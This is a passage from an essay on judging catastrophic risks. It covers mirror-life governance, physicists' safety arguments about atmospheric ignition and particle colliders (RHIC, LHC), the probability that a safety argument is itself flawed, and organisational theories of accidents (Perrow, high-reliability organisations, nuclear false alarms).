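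If the warning is correct, the 2019 project came close to Bostrom's Type-0. Well-meaning experts agreed to go ahead, and a vote among them would not have helped, because they had all missed the same danger. A few chemists had pointed it out in 1992, but the organism then seemed too remote for anyone to worry about. An outsider, Kevin Esvelt, raised the question again. He studies how to keep genetic technologies from spreading out of control, and he began to look into mirror life with money from a charitable funder. In 2022 he took his concerns to Relman, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists, and none of them could reassure him.

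Adamala and colleagues, nearly 40 scientists in all, published their warning in *Science* in December 2024, with a 299-page technical report. Some of them had received the 2019 grant. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence of safety appears, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the scientists expected in their report that well-intentioned research would otherwise probably lead to mirror life eventually.

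### The dissent

The leading critic is Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China builds mirror-image molecules. Zhu (2025) argued in *Nature* that a mirror organism is far beyond present science, since nobody can yet assemble even an ordinary self-copying cell from its parts. Mirror molecules are already useful because they last longer in the body than natural ones and provoke a milder immune response, and dozens are in development as possible drugs. He compares restricting this research now to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity.

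Others doubt the danger itself. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington argues that mirror bacteria would compete poorly with ordinary ones and not survive well. Zhu points out that some of the sugars on the surface of ordinary cells already come in both mirror-image forms, so the immune system might recognise more of a mirror bacterium than the warning suggests. In Cara (2026), *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, the materials scientist Richard Robinson says nobody knows whether such organisms would be viable or stable outside controlled conditions.

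These are good reasons to be uncertain, but they don't justify making the organism. Someone can reject the ruin argument, which lets no benefit outweigh a risk of extinction, and still require a very large benefit before accepting some chance of catastrophe. If the chance of killing everyone were one in 1,000, the expected loss would be about eight million lives, counting only people alive today. A mirror bacterium might make drugs more cheaply, but most of the uses on Zhu's list need only mirror molecules. Zhu thinks it should be uncontroversial to prohibit creating anything, mirror-image or not, that could endanger health or the environment.

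The practical dispute is therefore about how soon to restrict earlier research. Adamala would stop before making some of the parts that a living mirror cell would need, while Zhu wants to develop some of these because they could speed up drug discovery. He proposes "adaptive governance", in which the rules change as knowledge grows. The first ordinary cell built from its parts would be a checkpoint, and he expects there would still be time after it to prevent harmful mirror organisms.

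Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, reply that there are few reliable warning signs, and that containment may become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Zhu's checkpoint is at least a visible sign, but it would be enough only if the gap between the ordinary cell and the mirror one were longer than governments need to act. If the gap were five years, a treaty as slow as the ban on CFCs would come a decade too late. Negotiators could avoid much of this problem by agreeing now on rules that take effect at the checkpoint.

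Trial and error is especially difficult with mirror life. According to the record of a British government meeting in January 2025, cited in *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* (2026), people won't understand many of the risks unless mirror life exists. But researchers could study some of the questions without an organism. For example, they could test at little risk how immune cells respond to mirror molecules, which can't copy themselves, and the results might strengthen or weaken the warning. Deutsch's argument for knowledge is most persuasive for experiments like these.

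### Where governance stands in late 2026

Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that mirror life could be created in ten to 30 years. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that no group is known to be trying to make it. Much of the restraint so far is voluntary or advisory. UNESCO has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror cells, and Germany's biological safety commission has endorsed the recommendations of Adamala and colleagues. In March 2026, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for clear "red lines" and suggested a global forum to set them.

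Funders have gone furthest, and several in the United States, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, refuse to pay for work aimed at creating mirror life. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* notes that Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Refusing money can stop an expensive project, but not if even one funder is willing to pay, and this protection will weaken as the parts get cheaper.

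Existing safety rules may also overlook these risks. Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, argues that oversight based on particular organisms and genetic sequences suits synthetic cells poorly, and that regulators should look at what a system can do and where people will use it. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (2026), by founding members of the US government's biosecurity advisory board, proposes that scientists answer a set of questions before any experiment that could do great harm. One is whether the work addresses a problem that must be solved to protect humanity from a significant threat. Creating a complete mirror organism would be hard to justify by that test today.

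The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, suggested that a code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders could prepare the way for stronger government action. It has since convened an international group of experts, including several from China, to recommend where to set the limits and who should enforce them. As of mid-November 2026, Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* still listed the group's report as forthcoming.

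Kalra and colleagues want the United States to work with China from the start, because an agreement among allies alone could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. They also want the United States to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is doing so. This is sensible if mirror life would be as uncontrollable as they fear, because a second programme would add another chance of an accident without protecting anyone from the first programme.

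They expect some people may try anyway, because they reject the warning, believe they can control the risk, or imagine they could use the organism as a weapon. Only the last reason involves a hostile motive. Glass told Noema that he can picture a drug company announcing that it will build mirror life, promising to keep it contained, and asking everyone to trust it.

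## Whether a safety argument can rule out an unexpected result

Before trusting such a company, people would want an argument that nothing terrible could happen. Physicists have had to give one at least twice, for the first atomic bomb and for particle colliders, and neither caused the feared disaster. But bomb designers at the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb were badly wrong about a later test, even though they used much the same kind of physics.

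### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 about eight physicists met at Berkeley to discuss atomic bombs. One of them, Edward Teller, raised the concern that a bomb could start a fusion reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy if they collide hard enough. The explosion might heat the air enough to start this fusion, and the energy released might then heat the surrounding air enough to keep it going.

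Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, reproduces a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, a fusion expert who was in the room when physicists discussed whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, called it "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to fuse, and found it "incredibly unlikely". According to Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, Oppenheimer and Compton decided that they needed experiments to be sure, because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Nobody had yet done so when the first bomb exploded at the Trinity test in July 1945.

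The surviving report on the question dates from 1946, a year after the test, so it may not match the calculations that the physicists relied on at the time. Its authors were Teller, his student Emil Konopinski and a technician, Cloyd Marvin. They reasoned that a fusion fire can spread only if it gains energy faster than it loses it. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they release up to 17.7 million electronvolts, about two million times what a molecule of natural gas gives off when it burns. But the fast nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, and the electrons give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. The physicists therefore calculated

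safety factor = energy lost to radiation / energy gained from fusion

and the fire dies out if this is above 1.

They didn't know how readily nitrogen fuses, so they assumed the worst, that any two nuclei that touched would react. They also assumed that all the energy released would stay where it was produced. Even so, energy losses were larger than gains at every temperature. But the ratio of losses to gains shrank as the air got hotter, falling to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees.

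No bomb could heat the air nearly that much. Bethe (1946) put the temperature of the air around an atomic bomb at about a million degrees, where the margin was many powers of ten. He also pointed out that the centres of ordinary stars are about 20 times hotter and contain the same elements as air and water, yet their nuclear fuel takes millions or billions of years to burn. Stars can keep burning only because their radiation escapes so slowly. Bethe treated the stars only as supporting evidence, because astronomers' estimates of their temperatures also depended on theory.

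The 1946 report expressed less certainty than Bethe did. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) notes that the report left open a distant chance that the fire could spread in some more complicated way. The report called for further work because its argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

Experimenters made the measurements in the early 1950s with an accelerator at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the laboratory didn't tell them why anyone wanted the data. Nitrogen fused less readily than the report had assumed, so its worst-case assumption had been cautious enough. But the report had left out another reaction, in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. This reaction could not have set the air on fire, but by the 1960s bomb tests had roughly doubled the proportion of carbon-14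 in the atmosphere.

### The "three in a million" figure

The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for a magazine in 1959 and reported that he would have cancelled the test if the chance of destroying the world had been greater than three in a million. In her account, the calculated chance was slightly lower. Her article is the source of the three in a million figure, which people often repeat as the chance the physicists calculated before going ahead anyway.

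Bethe wrote in the 1970s that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had been no chance whatever of igniting the atmosphere. When Kent asked about the number in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up and that it was "far, far too large". Kent found nothing in the 1946 report from which anyone could have calculated the number. But Compton never corrected Buck's account, so Kent infers that Compton probably did give it. Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, nine times smaller than Buck's three in a million, so someone seems to have miscopied the number.

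The figure therefore doesn't measure the danger in 1945. If Compton did give it, it shows roughly how much risk he thought was worth taking during a war.

### Castle Bravo

The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb also had to decide which nuclei would react. Their fuel contained two kinds of lithium, and they treated lithium-7, which made up most of the fuel, as nearly inert. But The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People Who Helped Build* explains that neutrons from the explosion turned the lithium-7 into helium and tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses very energetically.

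Castle Bravo's 15-megaton yield was between 2.1 and 2.5 times the prediction, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's figures. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Castle Bravo* (2017) puts it at more than two and a half times. An error that size would have exceeded a safety factor of 1.6, but not a margin of many powers of ten.

The two calculations also handled ignorance differently. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller didn't know how nitrogen would behave, so in their 1946 report they assumed that it would react as much as possible. The Bravo designers used their best guess about lithium-7, which is fine for designing a bomb, but a safety argument needs the worst case. If they had assumed that all the lithium would react, they would have predicted a much larger explosion and could have moved people further away.

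Even a worst-case assumption covers only the reactions that somebody has thought of. The Bravo designers at least knew that the lithium-7 was there.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose a team of experts reports that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of ending in catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of catastrophe if the team's argument is sound. Call the catastrophe X, and let A mean that the argument is sound. The chance that people should care about is

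P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. The experts' report supplies only P(X|A).

In the paper's example, P(X|A) is one in a billion, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed there is a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The first term is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

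The same formula applies when experts call a catastrophe impossible. They have then shown that P(X|A) is zero, but the second term remains.

With most estimates, a mistake could just as easily mean that the experts had overestimated the danger as underestimated it. But when the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower, while it could be much higher. If the experts had put the risk at 10%, a small chance of a flaw would hardly matter.

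The overall risk depends as much on P(X|not A) as on how often experts are wrong. The table shows the overall risk when the experts report a risk of one in a billion.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | If flawed, 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe | If flawed, 1 in 1,000 | If flawed, 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 91 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
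| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 91 million | 1 in 990 million |

P(X|not A) is the harder number to estimate, because we have to judge how likely the catastrophe would be without the main reason for dismissing it. The probability is practically zero for dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but nobody has suggested how it could, and holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to do so. Ord and colleagues use this example to answer the complaint that their method would forbid everything. The method becomes important only when somebody has described a plausible way for the catastrophe to happen.

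They also apply the method to their own reasoning. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and people should take the one-in-a-billion estimate at face value. The remaining 10% chance that the risk is one in a million still raises the overall risk to about one in 10 million.

### How often experts are wrong

Ord and colleagues take their main evidence from medical research, where journals had formally retracted about 6 papers per 100,000. One statistical model suggested that the retraction rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2% of cases, even though they know that a mistake could kill someone. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

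Many of these errors would not reverse a paper's conclusion, and physicists may be more careful, but plenty of serious errors never lead to a retraction. One in 1,000 seems a reasonable guess for a single argument that nobody has tried hard to break, but it is probably too high for one that critics have attacked for years.

Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds. The theory (T) may be wrong, the model (M) that applies the theory to the case may leave something out, or somebody may make a mistake in the calculation (C). The chance that the argument is sound is then

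P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

where each letter now means that this part is good enough for the purpose. If each part has a 99% chance of being good enough, the whole argument has about a 97% chance.

The physicist Lord Kelvin underestimated the Earth's age because his theory was incomplete. He calculated how long the planet would have taken to cool and got 20 to 40 million years, about a hundredth of the true figure, because nobody had yet discovered that radioactivity heats the rock. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test, the model failed because physicists understood nuclear reactions in general but had left out an important one. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

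The machine-checked proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 make calculation errors much less likely, but checking a proof can't show whether a theory is true or whether a model is complete.

### Strangelets and the Moon

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it could destroy the Earth, so the laboratory's director asked four physicists to investigate. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999), covers black holes, a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, and "strangelets".

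A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the two kinds of quark in ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb a nucleus, becoming positively charged. It would then capture electrons until it was negative again and could attract another nucleus. The physicists knew of nothing that would stop this cycle before the whole planet had been converted into strange matter.

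This could happen only if strange matter were stable, tiny lumps of it lasted, the collider could make them, and their charge were negative. Busza and colleagues thought each of these unlikely. For instance, the collisions would be far too hot for a cold, dense lump to form easily.

They also offered evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for billions of years. These have caused about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei, and the Moon hasn't turned into strange matter. RHIC would produce about 200 billion collisions between gold nuclei in ten years. Iron nuclei are lighter than gold nuclei but similar enough for the comparison.

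But in a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the debris flies on at high speed, and a strangelet would probably break up before it stopped. Busza and colleagues therefore estimated how many would survive. On one set of cautious assumptions, the Moon would have had about 10,000 surviving strangelets for each one that RHIC would make, which they described as "a comfortable margin of error".

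### Kent's criticism

Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, showed that the margin was nothing like comfortable. Let q be the number of dangerous strangelets that RHIC would be expected to make in ten years. If q is small, it is also roughly the chance of destroying the Earth. The Moon should have had 10,000 times as many, so its chance of surviving until now would be

e^(−10,000q)

If q were 1, the Moon would almost certainly be gone. But if q were one in 10,000, the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its existence is hardly evidence against a risk of that size. At 95% confidence, its survival shows only that the risk is below about three in 10,000. Kent suspects that the authors ruled out a high chance of catastrophe but overlooked the need to rule out a small one.

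(Kent's paper originally gave the published bound as two in 10,000. He had doubled it by mistake, and corrected it to about one in 10,000 in 2015 after a reader queried the number.)

A second group of physicists, Dar, De Rujula and Heinz, avoided the problem of speed by looking at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of the strangelets from these collisions would drift slowly enough to end up in new stars, which they would destroy in explosions like supernovae. Since astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, the physicists concluded that the risk from RHIC was below 2 in 100 million over ten years. They said this made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But if the risk were as high as their limit, the collider would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth within that time.

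Kent mainly objected that nobody had compared these limits with the size of the loss. With six billion people alive, a risk of 2 in 100 million means 120 expected deaths, and a risk of one in 10,000 means 600,000. Kent doubted that any government would approve a physics experiment certain to kill 120 people. The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But this is the usual way to compare risks of different sizes, and ignoring the number of people at risk would mean treating an accident that killed everyone as no worse than one that killed a single person.

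Both groups had calculated upper limits on the risk, and Kent stressed that the real risk might well be zero. He asked whether the limits were good enough by themselves, as the groups had originally claimed.

After Kent's criticism, Busza and colleagues withdrew the reassuring descriptions. They also refined the calculation, which lowered the weakest limit to about one in 100,000, and said that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. They now relied mainly on the theoretical arguments, which they had always considered sufficient. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never asked the government to approve the collider again based on the revised report, and in 2003 its website still linked to the original.

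Ord and colleagues add that the supernova argument takes about 30 steps. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%. If the chance of catastrophe given an error in the argument were more than about one in 150,000, the resulting risk would exceed the limit of 2 in 100 million. In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found and repaired a different gap, which was that only people whose planet has survived can look at the record.

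### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started in 2008, reaches much higher energies. By then the main worry was black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how the reasons for dismissing this worry had changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams calculated that the LHC might make tiny ones if space has extra dimensions. CERN's 2003 safety report relied on Stephen Hawking's prediction that such black holes would evaporate almost at once, but in 2004 a pioneer of the theory behind that prediction questioned it.

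The 2008 safety case doesn't depend on any one of these claims. It again starts with cosmic rays. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculate that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays have hit the Earth with at least as much energy as an LHC collision. The LHC was expected to produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of its two main detectors, so the Earth has already been through the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC experiments. This is enough to dismiss some of the other fears, such as a collapse of empty space, for which the speed of the debris wouldn't matter.

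Speed does matter for black holes, since those made by cosmic rays might pass straight through the Earth while a few made by the LHC stayed behind. The physicists Giddings and Mangano therefore built the case in layers:

1. Black holes this small should evaporate. Even without Hawking's theory, quantum mechanics implies that anything made from colliding particles can decay back into them.
2. If they were stable, most would have an electric charge. The Earth would have stopped the charged ones that cosmic rays made, and it has come to no harm.
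3. If they were both stable and neutral, they would grow either very slowly or quickly. If slowly, the Earth would last for billions of years. If quickly, they would already have destroyed dense stars such as white dwarfs, which can stop even neutral black holes, and astronomers can see that these stars are still there.

Ord and colleagues criticise safety reports in general, but they praise this approach because each argument covers some of the doubt left by the one before it. If three independent arguments each have a one in 100 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. Using several independent arguments is also the physicists' best reply to the flawed-argument formula. Busza and colleagues had similarly argued that strangelets from RHIC could do harm only if several separate theoretical arguments were all wrong.

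As with a laboratory's safeguards, the arguments' chances of failure can't simply be multiplied if they share a mistake. Kent points out that the limits from cosmic rays also rest on theoretical assumptions, so one surprise in the theory could undermine both those limits and the theoretical argument. But for black holes, the connection between the first two arguments helps. Both would fail only if a black hole didn't evaporate but did lose its charge. Ellis and colleagues explain that evaporation and charge loss depend on very similar physics, so if one doesn't happen, the other probably doesn't either. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would then have stopped inside the Earth long ago.

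Independent reviewers are harder to find than independent arguments. The 2008 LHC safety review had five authors, four of whom worked at CERN. Johnson reports that one of them, John Ellis, later called such reviews a "foregone conclusion" because the cosmic-ray argument always gives the same answer. If so, outsiders learn very little from the reviewers' conclusion that the LHC is safe, and have to judge the reasons for themselves. No court has ruled on the physics, because the lawsuits that Johnson (2009) describes in *The Black Hole Case* all failed first on jurisdiction or similar grounds.

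Repeated checks can miss even a simple mistake. In 2007, during the LHC's construction, one of its magnet units burst in a test because the designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces, and four engineering reviews had missed the error. The reviewers probably shared a blind spot, like the experts who backed mirror bacteria in 2019.

The black-hole argument still looks strong to anyone who accepts the astronomy, because its final part doesn't depend on any theory of how black holes evaporate. It does about as well as an argument can at ruling out the dangers physicists have described. It would also rule out many they haven't thought of, as long as cosmic rays would have caused them too.

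### How much doubt is acceptable

Ord and colleagues weren't satisfied even with the 2008 safety case for the LHC. If people would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the total risk of catastrophe would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety case had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it overly bold to assume this without an argument.

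A physicist could reply that the catastrophe needs extra dimensions of the right kind, black holes that break well-tested laws, and some reason why cosmic rays haven't already done the damage. An error in the calculations about white dwarfs would not make any of these likely. For the LHC, 0.15% therefore seems too high, though nobody can calculate the right figure.

Kent suggested a much stricter limit. British rules for nuclear waste limited the risk of an event that would kill about five people to one in a million per year. A limit consistent with those rules would be about one in 10¹⁵ per year for an event that would kill everyone, and he thought that counting future generations could lower it to one in 10²². A single argument with a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed could not show that a risk was below such a limit, unless the catastrophe would be almost impossible even if the argument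 were flawed. Kent accepted that the benefits of an experiment might justify a looser limit, but he wanted people to say so openly instead of calling the risk negligible.

Some officials at Brookhaven and CERN preferred an "asteroid test", which would allow any experiment less likely to cause extinction than an asteroid impact, a risk of about one in a billion per year. Kent objected that although everyone alive will die of something, this would not excuse an industry that killed another 10,000 people a year.

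The asteroid test also doesn't account for how many experiments there will be. Suppose every new kind of experiment carries a one in a million risk, almost all of it from possible mistakes in the safety argument. A hundred such experiments in a century would use up the entire 0.01% risk allowed by the safety target, and a thousand would carry about ten times that risk. Each team of experts might still honestly report a far smaller risk.

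Better procedures could reduce these mistakes. Kent wanted people to agree on an acceptable risk well before an experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in it. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), he had already proposed that one group argue for an experiment's safety and another argue against it. Ord and colleagues also recommend opposing teams, as well as independent groups that repeat the calculations. Kent thought Brookhaven could have tested the new physics cautiously before running the full experiment. The Oak Ridge measurements were such a test for nitrogen, but they came after the first bombs had exploded.

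Unexpected results are easier to rule out in physics than in biology. Cosmic rays have already caused most of the kinds of collisions that a collider produces, and a few well-tested laws limit what can happen. There is no such natural record for mirror bacteria, and no small set of equations describes all the ways an immune system or a forest might respond to them. A biologist who claimed that the risk was one in a billion would have little to support the claim except the argument itself.

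## Whether organisations can keep operator errors from becoming disasters

People who know every danger of a technology must still replace the filters, close the valves and read the gauges correctly for as long as they keep it, and they will sometimes fail. Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026), in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, cite experiments in which people moving liquid with a pipette made between 1 and 26 errors per 1,000 steps. At the lowest rate, someone who performs 500 steps a day makes a mistake every other day on average.

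Social scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether an organisation can stop ordinary mistakes from growing into disasters. Some think certain systems will eventually have a serious accident however well people run them, while others have studied organisations that run dangerous systems for years with very few serious failures.

### Normal accidents

In *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow summarises a theory he developed after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Any part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures and operators, so engineers add backups and alarms. These deal with most failures, but occasionally two or more small failures combine in a way nobody anticipated and get past the safeguards.

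Operator errors are most likely to become disasters in a system with what Perrow calls interactive complexity. The parts of such a system affect one another in many ways, for instance by sharing a power supply or when one process heats another, and the operators can see what is happening only through instruments. A system with 1,000 parts has about 500,000 pairs of parts and 166 million groups of three, so nobody can test every combination.

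A surprising combination of failures need not be serious if people have time to work it out. In a tightly coupled system they don't, because the process can't be paused, its steps must follow a fixed order, and there is little slack. A university is complex but has enough slack to find a substitute for an absent teacher. Dams are tightly coupled, though their failures are usually easy to understand. Perrow thinks that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear plants, will eventually have an accident that their safeguards can't stop. He calls this a normal accident because it comes from the nature of the system, although it may be very rare.

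At Three Mile Island, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left the valves in their pipes shut after maintenance. Pressure rose in the reactor and a relief valve opened, as it should, but then it stuck open and cooling water escaped. A recently installed light seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. Other instruments suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, as they had been trained to do. Over half the core melted. Perrow thinks the whole core could have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not realised what was wrong. Three of the four failures had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own.

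The light was itself a safety measure. In 1966 something similar had happened at the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where a metal plate that engineers had added as an extra precaution broke loose, blocked the coolant and caused part of the fuel to melt. If safeguards can cause accidents, adding more of them eventually stops helping. A simple formula shows why:

yearly risk = h × qⁿ + n × r

Here h is how often a dangerous event starts, n is the number of safeguards, q is the chance that each one misses the event, and r is the yearly chance that a safeguard itself causes a disaster. Suppose a dangerous event starts once every ten years, each safeguard independently misses one event in ten, and r is one in 10,000.

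| Safeguards | Risk they fail to stop | Risk they add | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.12% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| 4 | 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.041% |
| 5 | 0.0001% | 0.05% | 0.0501% |

The total risk is lowest with three safeguards, at about 4% per century, which is 400 times the safety target of 0.01%. Adding more safeguards would not lower the risk further, so engineers would need to make them simpler or more reliable.

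Perrow also sees a dilemma in how to run such systems. They need central control because they are tightly coupled, so there is no time for debate, and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But they are also complex, and the operators on the spot need the freedom to act because they are the ones who can make sense of an odd combination of failures. He doubts that an organisation can be both centralised and decentralised, and concludes that people should abandon, shrink or redesign the systems that could kill hundreds at a time.

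Perrow's theory is less helpful for judging how often accidents will happen. Frequency matters because an inevitable accident that happens once a century might end humanity, while one that happens once in a hundred million years would hardly affect its survival. The theory also explains fewer disasters than its fame suggests. Perrow says that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* space shuttle and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were not normal accidents, because designers, managers and workers had all made large, avoidable mistakes. He blames such accidents on pressure to produce, on investigators who find it convenient to blame operators, and on companies that leave the public to bear the risk.

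After Bhopal, where a gas leak in India killed thousands, the US government counted 17 releases in 20 years at American plants that could have been as deadly. They were less deadly because the wind, the time of day or the distance to the nearest houses happened to be favourable. Perrow takes this as evidence that catastrophes are hard to produce. That is less reassuring about an organism that spreads from person to person, since its release would need fewer coincidences to become a catastrophe.

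### High-reliability organisations

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, agreed that both experience and theory supported Perrow's view, but they had noticed a few organisations that seemed to be exceptions. To learn how these worked, they studied a Californian electricity grid, American air traffic control and, most closely, flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers.

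Rochlin and colleagues came to think that crew turnover helped aircraft carriers operate safely in conditions that would seem to make accidents likely. Jets land on a short, moving runway among fuel and live weapons, many of the crew are about 20 years old, and almost the whole crew changes every forty months. Because new people are always arriving, training never stops, and all but the most junior are teachers as well as trainees. Newcomers question old habits, and long-serving petty officers defend the ones that have a purpose. The researchers thought stability and routine were dangerous because they lead people to relax.

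The carriers also seem to have found a way around Perrow's dilemma. Formally, the ship has a steep hierarchy, but during flight operations people defer to whoever knows the job. Even the lowest-ranking sailors on deck have a duty to stop all flights if they see something wrong, and nobody punishes them for a false alarm. Karl Weick, a psychologist who studied such organisations, described a seaman who reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. The crew sent aircraft to land elsewhere until the tool was found, and the next day the seaman's commander praised him in public.

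Air traffic controllers rely more on having several people watch for the same error. La Porte and Paula Consolini saw that when traffic became heavy, other controllers gathered beside a busy colleague to look for conflicts between aircraft, then left when traffic eased.

The researchers chose these organisations because they were already doing well, so the studies can't show how often others with the same habits fail. Roberts later acknowledged in *Organizing for Reliability* that the original research had looked at parts of larger organisations, which might not represent the whole. *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World*, a more recent study of air traffic control, found a gap between theory and practice.

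Aircraft carriers and air traffic control may also be easier to run safely than they look. A sailor can stop flight operations, and controllers can keep aircraft further apart. Perrow points out that separation rules and narrow air routes have loosened the coupling in air traffic control, which means that a problem with one aircraft is less likely to spread quickly to others. Its good record therefore partly supports his advice to redesign dangerous systems.

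The carriers became reliable only after serious accidents. Rochlin and colleagues describe the Navy's written procedures as a "book of historical errors". In 1954, the US Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft. In 1967, a stray rocket started a fire on the carrier *Forrestal* that killed 134 people. Two separate precautions should have prevented the rocket from firing, but the crew had relaxed both to save time, partly because each seemed to make the other unnecessary.

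Reliability of this kind is also expensive to maintain. Rochlin and colleagues followed one carrier that cut its pre-deployment training by two weeks to save money, and found that the risks to crew and equipment were visibly higher.

### Nuclear weapons and false alarms

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. This history should have favoured high reliability theory, because the military had plenty of money, strict discipline, constant training and strong reasons to avoid an accident.

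Scott Sagan found many near misses, several of them caused by safety measures. In the 1960s the US Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether a sudden loss of contact meant an attack. In January 1968 a bomber on this mission caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion could have destroyed the radar and looked like an attack.

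He concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better, and added two reasons for pessimism. People in a confusing organisation can attend to only a few of its problems. Groups within it also protect their own interests, so they may hide mistakes or learn the wrong lesson from them. He also argued that backups can make people careless, because each person assumes that someone else will catch the error.

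Three false warnings of nuclear attack show how much depended on design and how much on luck.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters and other command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Missile crews went on alert, and fighters took off. The president's emergency command aircraft also took off, though the president was not on board. Within about six minutes, officers had checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. They could do this because the military had deliberately built separate sensors to allow such a check. The Air Force then spent millions of dollars building a separate site for tests.

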